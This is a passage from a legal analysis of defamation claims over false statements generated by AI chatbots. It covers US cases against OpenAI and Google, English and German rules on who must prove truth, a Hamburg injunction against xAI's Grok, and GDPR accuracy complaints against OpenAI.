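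The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would make a company liable for every mistaken output however much care it took, which would amount to strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. A better-prepared claimant might have named a precaution, such as a check that stops the model from accusing a named person of a crime when it has no document to cite.

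Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on this subject, and had not shown actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce invented answers were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. Eric Goldman's blog notes that if care is judged by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet. The disclaimers also mattered here, because Cason counted the effort to warn users as evidence of care.

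The last ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that the output had not harmed him, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The case is therefore a limited guide to fault, since no one at OpenAI had received a complaint and then let the accusation continue.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had complained several times. Claims Journal reports that he had earlier brought a similar case against Meta, which he later dropped. His *Complaint* (2025) accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" through its AI products for nearly two years. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss it. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) took the facts from the complaint, as a judge must at that stage, and stressed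 that she was not endorsing them.

By this account, Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked Starbuck to a white supremacist in 2023. He posted about it on X on 13 December, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He posted again that month. He sent written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and they reached Google's legal department.

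He is suing over 22 outputs, all generated after those two letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife (who does not exist) and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four place him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He also alleges that Google's system made up sources for its claims.

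Adams noted that Google did not contend that any of this was true, so the burden of proving falsity played no part in the ruling. Google would have gained nothing by disputing the facts at this stage, because the judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true. It may still dispute them later, though it is hard to see how it would argue that outputs like these are true. The parties argued over whether anyone had received the statements, whether anybody at Google was at fault, and whether Starbuck had suffered damage.

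Delaware's rules contributed a lot to the result. A complaint there survives if success is possible, even if it is not probable, and the judge draws every reasonable inference in the claimant's favour. Federal courts require more. Google objected that Starbuck had not shown actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and Adams replied that this standard applies to proof after discovery, not to a complaint.

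Libel requires that someone other than the claimant receive the statement. Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him in 2025 after seeing false claims from Google's AI, one of whom apparently believed he had been at the riot. He also relied on the chatbot's own "admission" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google pointed out that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot about this and disbelieve it about everything else. Adams accepted the number for the time being, because the system might have tracked its users and reported the figure correctly. She did the same with a second "admission", that Google had deliberately engineered the system to damage people its executives disagreed with politically. Her acceptance did not settle what such statements are worth as evidence, and Volokh called them "red herrings" on his blog, The Volokh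 Conspiracy (2025).

Google also relied on Walters and on its own disclaimers. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl had seen. No one had yet shown which warnings, if any, appeared to the people who asked about Starbuck. Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove that the recipient believed the statement, so the part of Walters based on Riehl's disbelief might not help Google even at trial.

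On fault, Adams applied the rule from Sullivan that claimants must show that the people responsible acted with actual malice. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers who control the outputs. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside the responsible group, since building and managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". The letters might have listed the same falsehoods, and the right people might have read them and done nothing although they could have acted. She had not seen the letters, which neither side had filed.

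The remaining issue was damage. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires a claimant to plead actual harm. Adams found that Starbuck's fear of attack and the distress it caused were enough even under that law, and so did not have to decide which state's law governs the case.

The judge left most of the hard questions undecided, including whose knowledge counts, what a disclaimer does, and whether any third party saw the 22 specific statements. She also did not rule on whether AI output can be libellous, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. Starbuck's own lawyer acknowledged that the two people who approached him would have to be identified and questioned. The decision shows that a claimant who has sent complaints can get as far as discovery in a lenient court, but it is weak evidence that such a claimant will win.

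### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case reached the same point in a federal court in Chicago, where the pleading standard is stricter. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. An Overview cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, although the article did not say he was serving one. In the series, the FBI sends Keene's character into a prison to gain the trust of a suspected serial killer, so this was probably a conflated claim.

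According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google told the court in January 2026 that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from reading Overviews as fact. In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he found a factual dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and that he treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Google's disclaimer argument has now failed to end a case early in both courts, though neither judge has rejected it.

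Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He alleges that an Overview of 15 June 2026 nevertheless repeated the claim that he was serving a life sentence. If he can prove the apology, it would be better evidence than Starbuck's letters, because it would show that someone at Google had acknowledged the error before it recurred. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

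The amended complaint also includes statements whose falsity Google could realistically contest. Overviews in July and September called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. In *Black Bird*, his character is in prison for drug dealing when the FBI recruits him. American courts forgive minor inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true. A jury may therefore have to decide how far "kingpin" is from the truth, and Keene would bear the burden of proof.

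### Room for error

The best argument for the American rule is still Brennan's, and it may apply more strongly to an AI company than to a newspaper. An editor who believes in a story has reasons to run it despite the legal risk. A provider gains as little from a single answer about a politician's conduct as a search engine does from a single link, and it can block all such answers at once with a filter. If it had to prove every damaging statement true, it would probably block them all. Cason made a similar point when she wrote that under Walters's theory of negligence OpenAI could not operate a large language model at all.

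Some judges also want courts to dismiss weak libel suits quickly, because the cost of defending them can silence people. Google cited Delaware decisions supporting this view. Adams traced the idea to federal courts, including one that spoke of giving reporters and bloggers "breathing room", and found no Delaware authority for requiring more of claimants at the start of a case. An AI company sued in Delaware may therefore have to pay for discovery even if the claimant has little chance of proving malice.

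The Sullivan decision made room for error to protect people who try to say something true and get details wrong. Nobody was trying to say that Starbuck had shot a man, so protecting that statement helps public debate only indirectly, by keeping a useful product on the market. Under Gertz, public figures get less protection partly because they can answer falsehoods in public. That reasoning also fits chatbots badly. Sullivan himself could read the same advertisement as everybody else, but a chatbot answers one user in private and may word its answer differently for the next. Starbuck posted on X, but he had no way of reaching the people who had received the false answers.

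### Notice, and a machine with no state of mind

Actual malice is a state of mind, and a program does not know or doubt that Walters embezzled money. If courts looked only at the program, public figures could never win, however absurd the accusation. Private claimants could still rely on negligence, which concerns the company's care and does not require anyone to have known the claim was false.

In "Large Libel Models?", Volokh focuses on what the people who run the program know. Before anyone complains, they have no idea what it will generate about a particular person. Once someone has shown them a specific false statement, a company that lets the system keep producing it is publishing a statement its own staff know to be false. When Starbuck's case began, Volokh applied this reasoning to it, writing that there might be actual malice if Google's executives and lawyers had actual knowledge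 of the falsehoods and the company continued to publish them.

The argument fits Sullivan, where the Court also considered what particular people knew, not what the newspaper had in its files. But it has a gap, because if Verrill writes to the provider that he never took the £14,000, its staff learn only that he denies it, and guilty people deny accusations too. American courts do not treat a bare denial as proof that a publisher who keeps publishing the claim is reckless. In Sullivan, the Court held that the newspaper's failure to retract at Sullivan's demand was not adequate evidence of malice.

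The provider's response to a denial could supply the missing evidence of fault. Just as an editor can check a denial against the reporter's notes, the provider's staff can look for the source their system relied on, and they will find none if the claim is fabricated. Continuing to publish an accusation of theft after the person has denied it and the staff have found no source looks reckless. Refusing to look might not protect the provider, because the Supreme Court held in Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, although merely failing to investigate does not. Notice helps the claimant much less when the model has repeated a claim from an article, because the staff would find the article and could reasonably believe it.

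It is also unclear how much a single complaint covers. Starbuck's first posts concerned the white supremacist, while the outputs in his lawsuit are mostly about sexual assault and other crimes. Google says that the earlier statements came from an older product and are not the ones he is suing over. Adams gave the posts some weight, partly because Google had merged Bard into its successor, Gemini. If a complaint covers only the exact falsehood it describes, Starbuck must write a new letter each time the system invents a new crime. If it covers everything the system may later invent, Google must answer for errors it could not foresee, which Cason thought unfair to OpenAI. A position between these is workable because, after the system has invented several crimes about the same man, Google's staff can foresee another without a general theory of hallucination.

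A public figure cannot recover for harm done before notice, whatever courts decide about notice itself. A private claimant can sue for negligence over that period, but needs an expert to say what a careful company would have done and someone else who saw the output. Verrill would probably lose on falsity first. A jury that could not tell whether he had taken the missing money would have to find for the company, even if the company had been careless, unless his state treated the matter as purely private and kept the common-law rule.

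## English and German law make the speaker prove truth

Tomas Verrill would probably lose an American libel case because nobody can tell whether he took the rowing club's money. In England and Germany, that uncertainty would count against the chatbot's provider. English judges kept the common-law presumption that a damaging statement is false, and German judges reach much the same result through a section of the criminal code. Verrill would still have to prove other parts of his claim, and in England the hardest may be showing that anyone thought worse of him.

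### What an English claimant has to prove

An English claimant must show that the defendant published a statement about them to someone else, and that its meaning would lower them in the eyes of reasonable people. They do not have to show carelessness, because English libel law imposes strict liability, as Binns and Edwards explain. They do not have to prove falsity either, because the court presumes it. Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* gives the defendant a defence if it can show, on the ordinary "more likely than not" standard, that what the words convey about the claimant is "substantially true".

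A provider's defence could therefore succeed even if the answer slightly misstated the sum Verrill took. If an answer makes several accusations and the provider proves only some of them, the defence still holds as long as the unproven ones do no serious further harm to the person's reputation. Proof that James Keene once dealt drugs would not excuse an AI Overview that called him a triple murderer.

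English judges also apply a repetition rule, under which someone who passes on an accusation has to prove that it is true, not just that somebody else made it. If the chatbot had written that "a former committee member says Verrill took the money", its provider would still have to prove that he took it.

Courts have not settled whether the provider of a language model publishes its answers. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of an automatically assembled search snippet that linked a training company's name with the word "scam". No one at Google reviewed the snippets, and he thought the company could not easily stop the words from reappearing. Binns and Edwards doubt that this judgment still holds. The Court of Appeal later held in Tamiz v Google that the company could become the publisher of material it hosted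 once it had notice of it, and an Australian court rejected Eady's reasoning because search engines operate as their owners intend. In December 2024, Binns and Edwards knew of no British, European or American ruling that directly settled whether a language model, or the company behind it, is a publisher in libel law.

Most large providers are also foreign. Section 9 of the Act bars an English court from hearing a claim against a defendant based outside the UK unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue, out of all the places where the statement appeared. Verrill could probably meet this test if the people asking about him live near his old club, but someone known in several countries would find it harder.

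### Whether anyone believed the chatbot

Under section 1 of the Act, a statement is not defamatory unless it "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. This requirement may decide most chatbot cases. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court treated serious harm as a question of fact about the statement's actual effect, so words that merely sound damaging are not enough. Judges may infer the harm from how grave the accusation is, how many people read it and whether any of them knew or were likely to meet the claimant.

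An English court can easily infer serious harm to reputation when a national newspaper accuses someone of fraud. A chatbot's answer may have reached only one person, and the provider can argue that this person saw a disclaimer, doubted the answer, checked it and thought no less of the claimant. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who asked ChatGPT about Mark Walters, did almost exactly that, so Walters would probably have lost in England too. The argument fits better under the serious harm test in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 than under defamatory meaning, where Judge Cason put it, because under section 1 a disclaimer matters only as far as it changed what actual readers thought.

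Ashley MacIsaac, the musician whom Google's summary wrongly linked to sexual offences, would do better because he could point to the venue that reportedly cancelled his concert. Brian Hood's case is less clear. Several people had read the claim that he was guilty, but they told him about it, so they may well have doubted it.

Section 1 also covers harm that is likely but has not yet happened. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* explain that this wording is for cases where the harm has not occurred when the action starts. Verrill could argue that the chatbot will give the same answer to the next employer who asks. The provider would reply that answers vary, or that it has already blocked this one. The presumption of falsity helps only a claimant who satisfies section 1, so a provider with no evidence about a rowing club's accounts has good reason to contest that point.

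### Section 186 and the risk of doubt

The German rule starts with section 186 of the Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who asserts or spreads a fact about another person that could bring them into contempt or lower them in public opinion, unless the fact is "erweislich wahr", demonstrably true (quoted by the research service of the Bundestag, 2022). Doubt normally favours the accused in a prosecution, but Ingelfinger (2011), in *GK Strafrecht IV*, explains that under section 186 the speaker bears the risk of being unable to prove the truth. *Lösung Fall 10*, a worked solution for law students, applies this to an accusation against a woman whose prosecution had ended for lack of evidence. In that solution, the accuser's sincere belief is no defence, and the dropped case shows that the accusation is not demonstrably true.

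According to the University of Bonn's *Verleumdung und ueble Nachrede*, a speaker can be punished for a statement that could be correct because the wrong lies in carelessly endangering another person's honour. A citizen who makes a damaging claim must have good reasons to believe it and be able to convey those reasons to others.

Section 823(2) of the Civil Code carries the rule into private law by making people liable if they break a statute that protects others, and section 1004(1) lets the victim seek an injunction. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 25 October 2005* (2005) shows how this works when records are missing. In 1996 a Berlin politician said on television that the premier of Brandenburg had served East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, for over 20 years as an unofficial collaborator. The premier had met Stasi officials as a church representative,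 and the Stasi had kept a file on him under a code name, but the file had been destroyed. Whether he had worked for the Stasi remained unproven. The court held that the constitution allowed the burden of proof to be placed on the Berlin politician, and it sent the case back because the lower court had been too lenient towards him.

Under German law, a person must prove that a claim about them is false if it does not harm their honour. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980), a Social Democrat denied having said that one should test how much the economy could bear, a remark his opponents had attributed to him in a model speech. The judges did not consider the remark dishonourable, so he had to prove that he never made it. His opponents, however, first had to specify when, how and to whom he had said it, so that he had something to refute.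 The same rule would probably apply to the quotation about robots and emotions that a clickbait site attributed to Reuben Binns. He would have to prove that he never said it, but only after the site had specified an occasion, and apparently there was none.

### Particulars and careful research

Two further rules soften the speaker's burden in German law. The duty to give particulars governs what the speaker must tell the court, and the rule on careful research concerns what the speaker did before making the claim.

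The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 1998* (1998) sets out the duty to give particulars. Two anti-cult associations had written an open letter calling an Austrian artist a promoter of Scientology, and he sued over their claims that he was one of its priests. The speaker must first name facts that support the accusation. If they cannot, the court treats it as false without taking evidence. The claimant must then answer those facts, and if they do not refute them, the court may presume the accusation true. If the claimant contests them, the court takes evidence in the usual way. The Constitutional Court faulted the lower court for relying on magazine articles in which the artist appeared to describe himself as a Scientologist, without examining his reply that he never approved them and had since distanced himself from the organisation.

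Section 193 of Germany's Criminal Code exempts statements made in pursuit of legitimate interests. Civil courts have read this to mean that, at least on matters of considerable public concern, they may not forbid a claim whose truth remains unresolved if the speaker investigated it diligently enough. In the 1980 case, an appeal court had used section 193 to move the burden of proof to the claimant. The title of Muckel's (2017) note on a further decision, of 28 June 2016, translates as "A factual claim that is not demonstrably true can be protected by freedom of expression".

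The duty of care grows with the harm the accusation could do, and it is stricter for the media than for individuals. A speaker may not present only the incriminating points and must disclose when their own research could not confirm the claim. Private individuals may usually rely on uncontested press reports, provided the reports support their claims. If a speaker took proper care and the claim later proves false, the statement was lawful when made and the speaker owes no damages, but they may not repeat it.

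On the Verrill evidence, a local journalist who interviewed both committee members and reported both accounts might have a defence if a judge thought the club's affairs important enough to the public. Someone who published only the hostile account would not have one.

### What careful research could mean for a model

The German duty of care concerns the particular accusation, so a provider has a weak defense if it shows only that it built its system well. That argument helped OpenAI in Georgia. For example, a provider that cuts its average error rate from 5% to 1% has still done no research on Verrill.

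Before a system with retrieval writes that somebody committed fraud, it could look for documents, check that they concern the right person and support the sentence, and report any dispute it finds. This would come close to the care the Constitutional Court expects of a human speaker, and the provider could show a judge the documents. Links alone would not be enough, since Oumi found that many AI Overviews made claims the linked pages did not support. Genuine press reports would not help either if they were about somebody else, as Martin Bernklau's court reports were.

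A provider also probably could not rely on press reports as freely as an individual can. Individuals have that allowance because they could otherwise hardly ever repeat what they read. A company that answers questions for millions of users looks more like the media, and it has the means to check the reports.

A complaint would then have more effect in Germany than in the United States, where a bare denial proves little about the publisher's state of mind. Under German law, a speaker who knows that a claim is in doubt may not present it as established. After a serious denial from Verrill, the provider should at least make its system describe the accusation as disputed, if it has any source for the accusation.

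English law has a looser counterpart in section 4 of the 2013 Act, which protects a defendant who "reasonably believed" that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Judges must allow for editorial judgement. The defence fits a newspaper that weighed a story and ran it. Before a complaint, nobody at the provider has formed a belief about publishing the sentence that accuses Verrill, and a general belief that chatbots are useful is not a belief about that statement. Staff could form such a belief after a complaint if they read the underlying article and decided to keep the answer.

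### The Hamburg order against xAI

The Hamburg Regional Court applied the German burden of proof to generated text on 23 September 2025. On 6 August, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had replied publicly to a user on X with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state money. Grok wrote that Campact, a political campaign group, got a high share of its funds from the federal government, and cited the television news programme "Tagesschau" and reports of the German parliament. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked for an injunction.

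LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025) required xAI to set out facts supporting the claim and make them credible, because the claim damaged Campact's reputation. This is the usual standard in urgent proceedings and is lower than full proof. xAI had the opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the point, so the judges treated the claim as "prozessual unwahr" (untrue for the purposes of the case), and Campact did not have to open its accounts.

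The judges gave no weight to the fact that a machine wrote the post. They pointed out that Grok described its own statements as fact-based, so users would be more inclined to believe them. They also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account. The order, which came less than seven weeks after the post, forbids xAI to repeat the claim and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, for German users and about a German association, not because Grok is generally available in Germany.

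The order is good evidence of how the burden works against a silent provider, but weaker evidence of what happens when a provider defends itself. To defend itself, xAI would have had to identify a particular report or grant, and the reply's vague list of sources would hardly have been enough. The post was also public, which made it easier to say that xAI had presented it as its own than it would be with an answer in a private chat. Munich's regional court has since granted an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews (LG München I, *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*).

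### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

Defendants have twice asked the European Court of Human Rights whether making them prove truth violates freedom of expression. The first was John McVicar, a journalist who had written that the Olympic sprinter Linford Christie took banned drugs. An English jury found against him, and he had to pay Christie's costs and stop repeating the allegation. In *McVicar v. the United Kingdom* (2002), he argued that Christie should have had to prove the allegation false, and that publishers would still check their facts then because they could still be sued.

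The judges unanimously disagreed. A newspaper ordinarily has to verify defamatory factual statements about private individuals unless there are special grounds to excuse it. Whether such grounds exist depends on how serious the accusation is and how far the newspaper could reasonably trust its sources. McVicar's article admitted that there was no direct evidence, and he seemed to have looked for strong evidence only after Christie sued. A provider that looks for a source only after Verrill complains is in a similar position.

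McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris, campaigners who had distributed a leaflet attacking the company. They defended themselves mostly without lawyers, in a case that took some 100 days of legal argument alone, and proved some of their statements true but not all. In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a defendant may have to prove truth, even when the claimant is a multinational. It nevertheless found a violation because the state had denied the two legal aid, which left them to withdraw and apologise or to prove serious allegations about a global company largely unaided. The court said that a state that lets companies sue must ensure "procedural fairness and equality of arms".

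This condition would seldom help a large provider, which will usually be much richer than the person it has accused. It might be more useful to a volunteer who runs a small chatbot on a freely available model. Both judgments hold only that states may place the burden on the defendant, so states remain free to choose the American rule.

### Grounds for a sentence nobody chose

The British government made the best case for the rule in Steel and Morris. It argued that people who choose to publish a factual claim can reasonably be expected to prove it, that the person the claim is about often cannot prove a negative, and that the burden is limited because the defendant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

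McVicar objected, citing Sullivan, that writers who fear losing in court will leave out true statements. The German Constitutional Court shares part of this worry. It warned in a 1998 order that if every statement that turned out to be untrue led to sanctions, people could safely say only what was irrefutable. If a club member was the only person who saw the treasurer pocket cash, a rule that requires proof may keep her from writing about it, even though it is true.

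Unlike that witness, a model without a source has only word patterns. If its provider blocks an accusation for which it can find no document, the public loses a truth only where the model had guessed right. The objection therefore has little force for fabricated or conflated claims, but much more for repeated ones. A newspaper may report a fraud on the word of confidential sources and be able to defend the story in court. The chatbot's provider does not know those sources, yet under the English repetition rule it must prove that the fraud happened. It would probably drop the story, however good the reporting. German law is more lenient while the report is uncontested, but people accused of fraud tend to contest such reports.

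The government's case is also weak where it relies on the defendant's choice to make the statement, since nobody at the provider chose to accuse Verrill. English law has never required a publisher to have intended to refer to the claimant. In Hulton v Jones (1910), a newspaper invented a churchwarden called Artemus Jones and placed him in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister of that name sued, and the House of Lords upheld his award although the writer had not meant him. In Newstead v London Express (1940), a report of a bigamy conviction was true of one Harold Newstead of Camberwell, and the Court of Appeal held that this was no answer to a claim by another man of that name. Hulton resembles a model's fabrication of a claim, and Newstead resembles its conflation of two people.

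In both cases, however, somebody at the newspaper had approved the words. English judges have also limited such liability. In O'Shea v MGN (2001), a judge refused to make a newspaper pay for an advertisement whose model happened to resemble the claimant, since no publisher could check for every lookalike. A provider could argue the same about the endless sentences its system might generate, but the argument fails for an accusation against a named person, because the system has the name before it writes the answer. The provider cannot foresee the sentence, but it can decide in advance what happens when no document supports the accusation.

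## Data protection law makes the company answer for accuracy

Tomas Verrill would not have to prove his innocence in an English or German libel case, but he would have to sue, and in England he would also have to show serious harm to his reputation. Under the GDPR he can complain to a data protection regulator free of charge, whether or not anyone believed the chatbot. The provider, as the controller, must be able to show that it follows the rules, including the accuracy principle. This gives him a strong position in theory, but by early 2026 no European regulator had published a decision on whether a false chatbot answer about a person breaks that principle, although complaints about this had been open since 2024.

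### Who has to show what

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, and what counts as inaccurate depends partly on why it uses the data. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, call this principle "the crocodile of data protection" because it has hardly changed since the 1970s.

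Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the principles and for being able to show that it does. Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, applied this rule to OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Controllers need a legal basis for using personal data, and the Garante asked which one OpenAI had chosen for training its models before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI produced an impact assessment first drafted in February 2023 and an undated analysis of its legitimate interests, neither of which showed that it had chosen a basis before it started. The Garante found a breach without having to prove that OpenAI had never considered the question. A court later annulled the decision for a different reason.

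The Court of Justice explained this duty in a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority (C-340/21). The theft did not by itself prove that the authority's security was inadequate, but the authority had to prove that its security was appropriate. If courts treat accuracy the same way, one false answer about Verrill would not alone establish a breach, but the provider would have to show what it does to prevent false accusations and what it did after he complained.

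Verrill also has rights that he can use against the provider directly.

| Provision | What Verrill must show | What the provider must show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Articles 5(1)(d) and 5(2) | Nothing, though a complaint needs an example of the output | That it took every reasonable step |
| Rectification, Article 16 | That the claim is inaccurate | Why any further proof it asks for is reasonable |
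| Erasure, Article 17 | A listed ground, such as unlawful processing | That freedom of expression and information makes it necessary to keep the claim |
| Restriction, Article 18(1)(a) | Only that he contests the claim's accuracy | That it has checked the claim, before it lifts the restriction |
| Objection, Article 21(1) | Reasons that relate to his own situation | Compelling legitimate grounds that override his interests |

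Article 17 does not list inaccuracy as a ground for erasure. Verrill would have to argue that keeping a false accusation is unlawful, or first succeed with an objection, which is a separate ground. The provider could then rely on the exception for freedom of expression and information, which protected Google in TU and RE as long as the falsehood was not obvious. Article 18 would help him most in the short term, though nobody has yet tested whether regulators would apply it literally to a chatbot.

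Article 21 is the most interesting of these rights for Verrill because he can use it without anyone deciding whether he took the money. It applies when a company relies on its legitimate interests as its legal basis. OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests to train its models and on its contracts with users to provide ChatGPT. Verrill has no contract with the provider, so legitimate interests are probably the only basis it could use for answers about him. He would say that he is losing work because of the accusation. The provider would then have to show a compelling reason to keep making it, which is hard to do for an accusation of theft that has no source. If a newspaper had reported a recent conviction, the provider could point to the report and to future employers' interest in knowing about it.

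### The evidence a person must bring for a correction

Article 16 does not specify how people must prove that data about them are inaccurate. The Court of Justice addressed this in Deldits (C-247/23) on 13 March 2025. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the claimant, VP, is an Iranian national who obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of a transgender identity. VP had provided certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stating that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority accepted this evidence but nevertheless registered VP as female.

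When VP asked for a correction, the authority demanded proof of gender reassignment surgery. The Court ruled that it could not. Lexxion notes that the Court assessed the demand under Article 23, which sets the conditions under which a state may restrict GDPR rights. According to Inside Privacy, an authority may still require "relevant and sufficient evidence" that the entry is wrong.

The Court asked for "relevant and sufficient" evidence in Deldits, as it had in TU and RE. In TU and RE that evidence had to make the inaccuracy manifest, whereas in Deldits it only had to establish that the data are inaccurate. This suggests that the manifest standard applies only to search engines and not to the GDPR as a whole, which would matter a great deal to someone like Verrill, whose evidence is good but contestable. Deldits is not conclusive, however, because VP's case was easy: the authority already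 held certificates that contradicted its own register, and nobody had a competing interest in publishing the wrong entry.

Deldits also does not settle who loses when the evidence is balanced. One answer is that the person loses, because Article 16 covers only inaccurate data and they have not established inaccuracy. The other is that the provider loses, because Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the accuracy principle, so it cannot keep an accusation it has no means of supporting.

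The better reading may be that the burden of proof depends on what the person asks for. A register must contain some entry for gender, so a person who wants a new entry should have to support it. A chatbot does not have to say why Verrill left the rowing club. He should bring evidence if he wants it to state that he left honestly, but if he only wants the accusation removed, the provider can comply without stating anything that might be untrue, so there is much less reason to make him prove the accusation false.

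### Two complaints from noyb

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI about false output. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI did not correct the date. According to the complaint, it said it could block personal data in responses to certain prompts, but could not block the date of birth without also blocking other information about the person.

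OpenAI had given the Garante a more hopeful account in November 2023. It said that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example through further training, and otherwise excluded the personal information from the output. Under both accounts, when correction fails, the person can have their information left out but cannot get an accurate answer. Binns and Edwards describe an earlier example, in which ChatGPT was telling people that Alexander Hanff was dead. When he asked OpenAI to erase his data in 2023, it apparently put a filter on his name. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete its models.

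Verrill has no public role and does not need a chatbot to describe him, so it would suit him if the chatbot said nothing about him. This would suit a politician or an author much less. They would lose a lot by disappearing from the product, and a wrong date of birth is a small error by comparison.

noyb (2025) filed the second complaint with Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were in a pond near their home in Trondheim, that he had tried to murder a third, and that he was serving 21 years in prison. The complaint states that nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the difference between their ages is close to the one in the story. These true details would make the answer more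 convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) alone. In it, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, to limit the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. The only proof of falsity is Holmen's own statement, as the annexes cited concern noyb's authority to act and the correspondence with OpenAI. That is reasonable here. A double child murder would have left a judgment and a great deal of press coverage, so a regulator could establish the truth quickly and the burden of proof would hardly matter.

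noyb's legal argument moves quickly from the false output to a breach. It quotes OpenAI's admission that output "may not always be accurate" and concludes that OpenAI in essence admits that its model cannot comply with the law. That conclusion does not follow if the law requires reasonable steps rather than perfection. The stronger point is what happened after Holmen complained, when, by noyb's account, OpenAI sent him a template answer. The complaint also concedes that OpenAI had since released a model that searches the web, which may make the story less likely to recur.

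Both cases ended up in Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. To avoid the Irish regulator, noyb had directed Holmen's complaint only at the American company, argued that the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff, and warned of the regulator's "protection by inaction". But by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the lead authority, according to noyb's case log. The case was still pending in late January 2026.

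The date-of-birth case moved more slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the log for that complaint, shows that the Austrian regulator first attempted a settlement and decided only in September 2024 that the case was not for Austria alone. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending around the end of that year, some 19 months after noyb filed it. Verrill could complain for free, but he could wait as long for an answer as the Munich manager waited for a judgment.

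### The Italian fine did not concern accuracy

Before the complaints, on 30 March 2023, Italy's Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts. It conditionally suspended the ban twelve days later. One condition was that OpenAI give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a tool to get inaccurate data that ChatGPT had generated about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The order did not specify what a person had to prove to use the tool.

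None of the €15 million that the Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024 was for inaccuracy, although news of the fine often appears alongside complaints about invented facts. The Garante fined the company €9 million for lacking a legal basis, informing the public inadequately and having no age checks, €5.68 million for failing to run the information campaign it had ordered, and €320,000 for not reporting a data breach.

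The Garante had also charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle. OpenAI answered that it had always told users not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source, that no language model can be right all the time, and that a 2023 study had found its models to have the lowest hallucination rate among the main services. The Garante called the legal question far from resolved. It classified the alleged breach as continuing, and so still under way when OpenAI's Irish company became its recognised EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante therefore sent the accuracy file to Ireland and kept only the breaches it regarded as finished.

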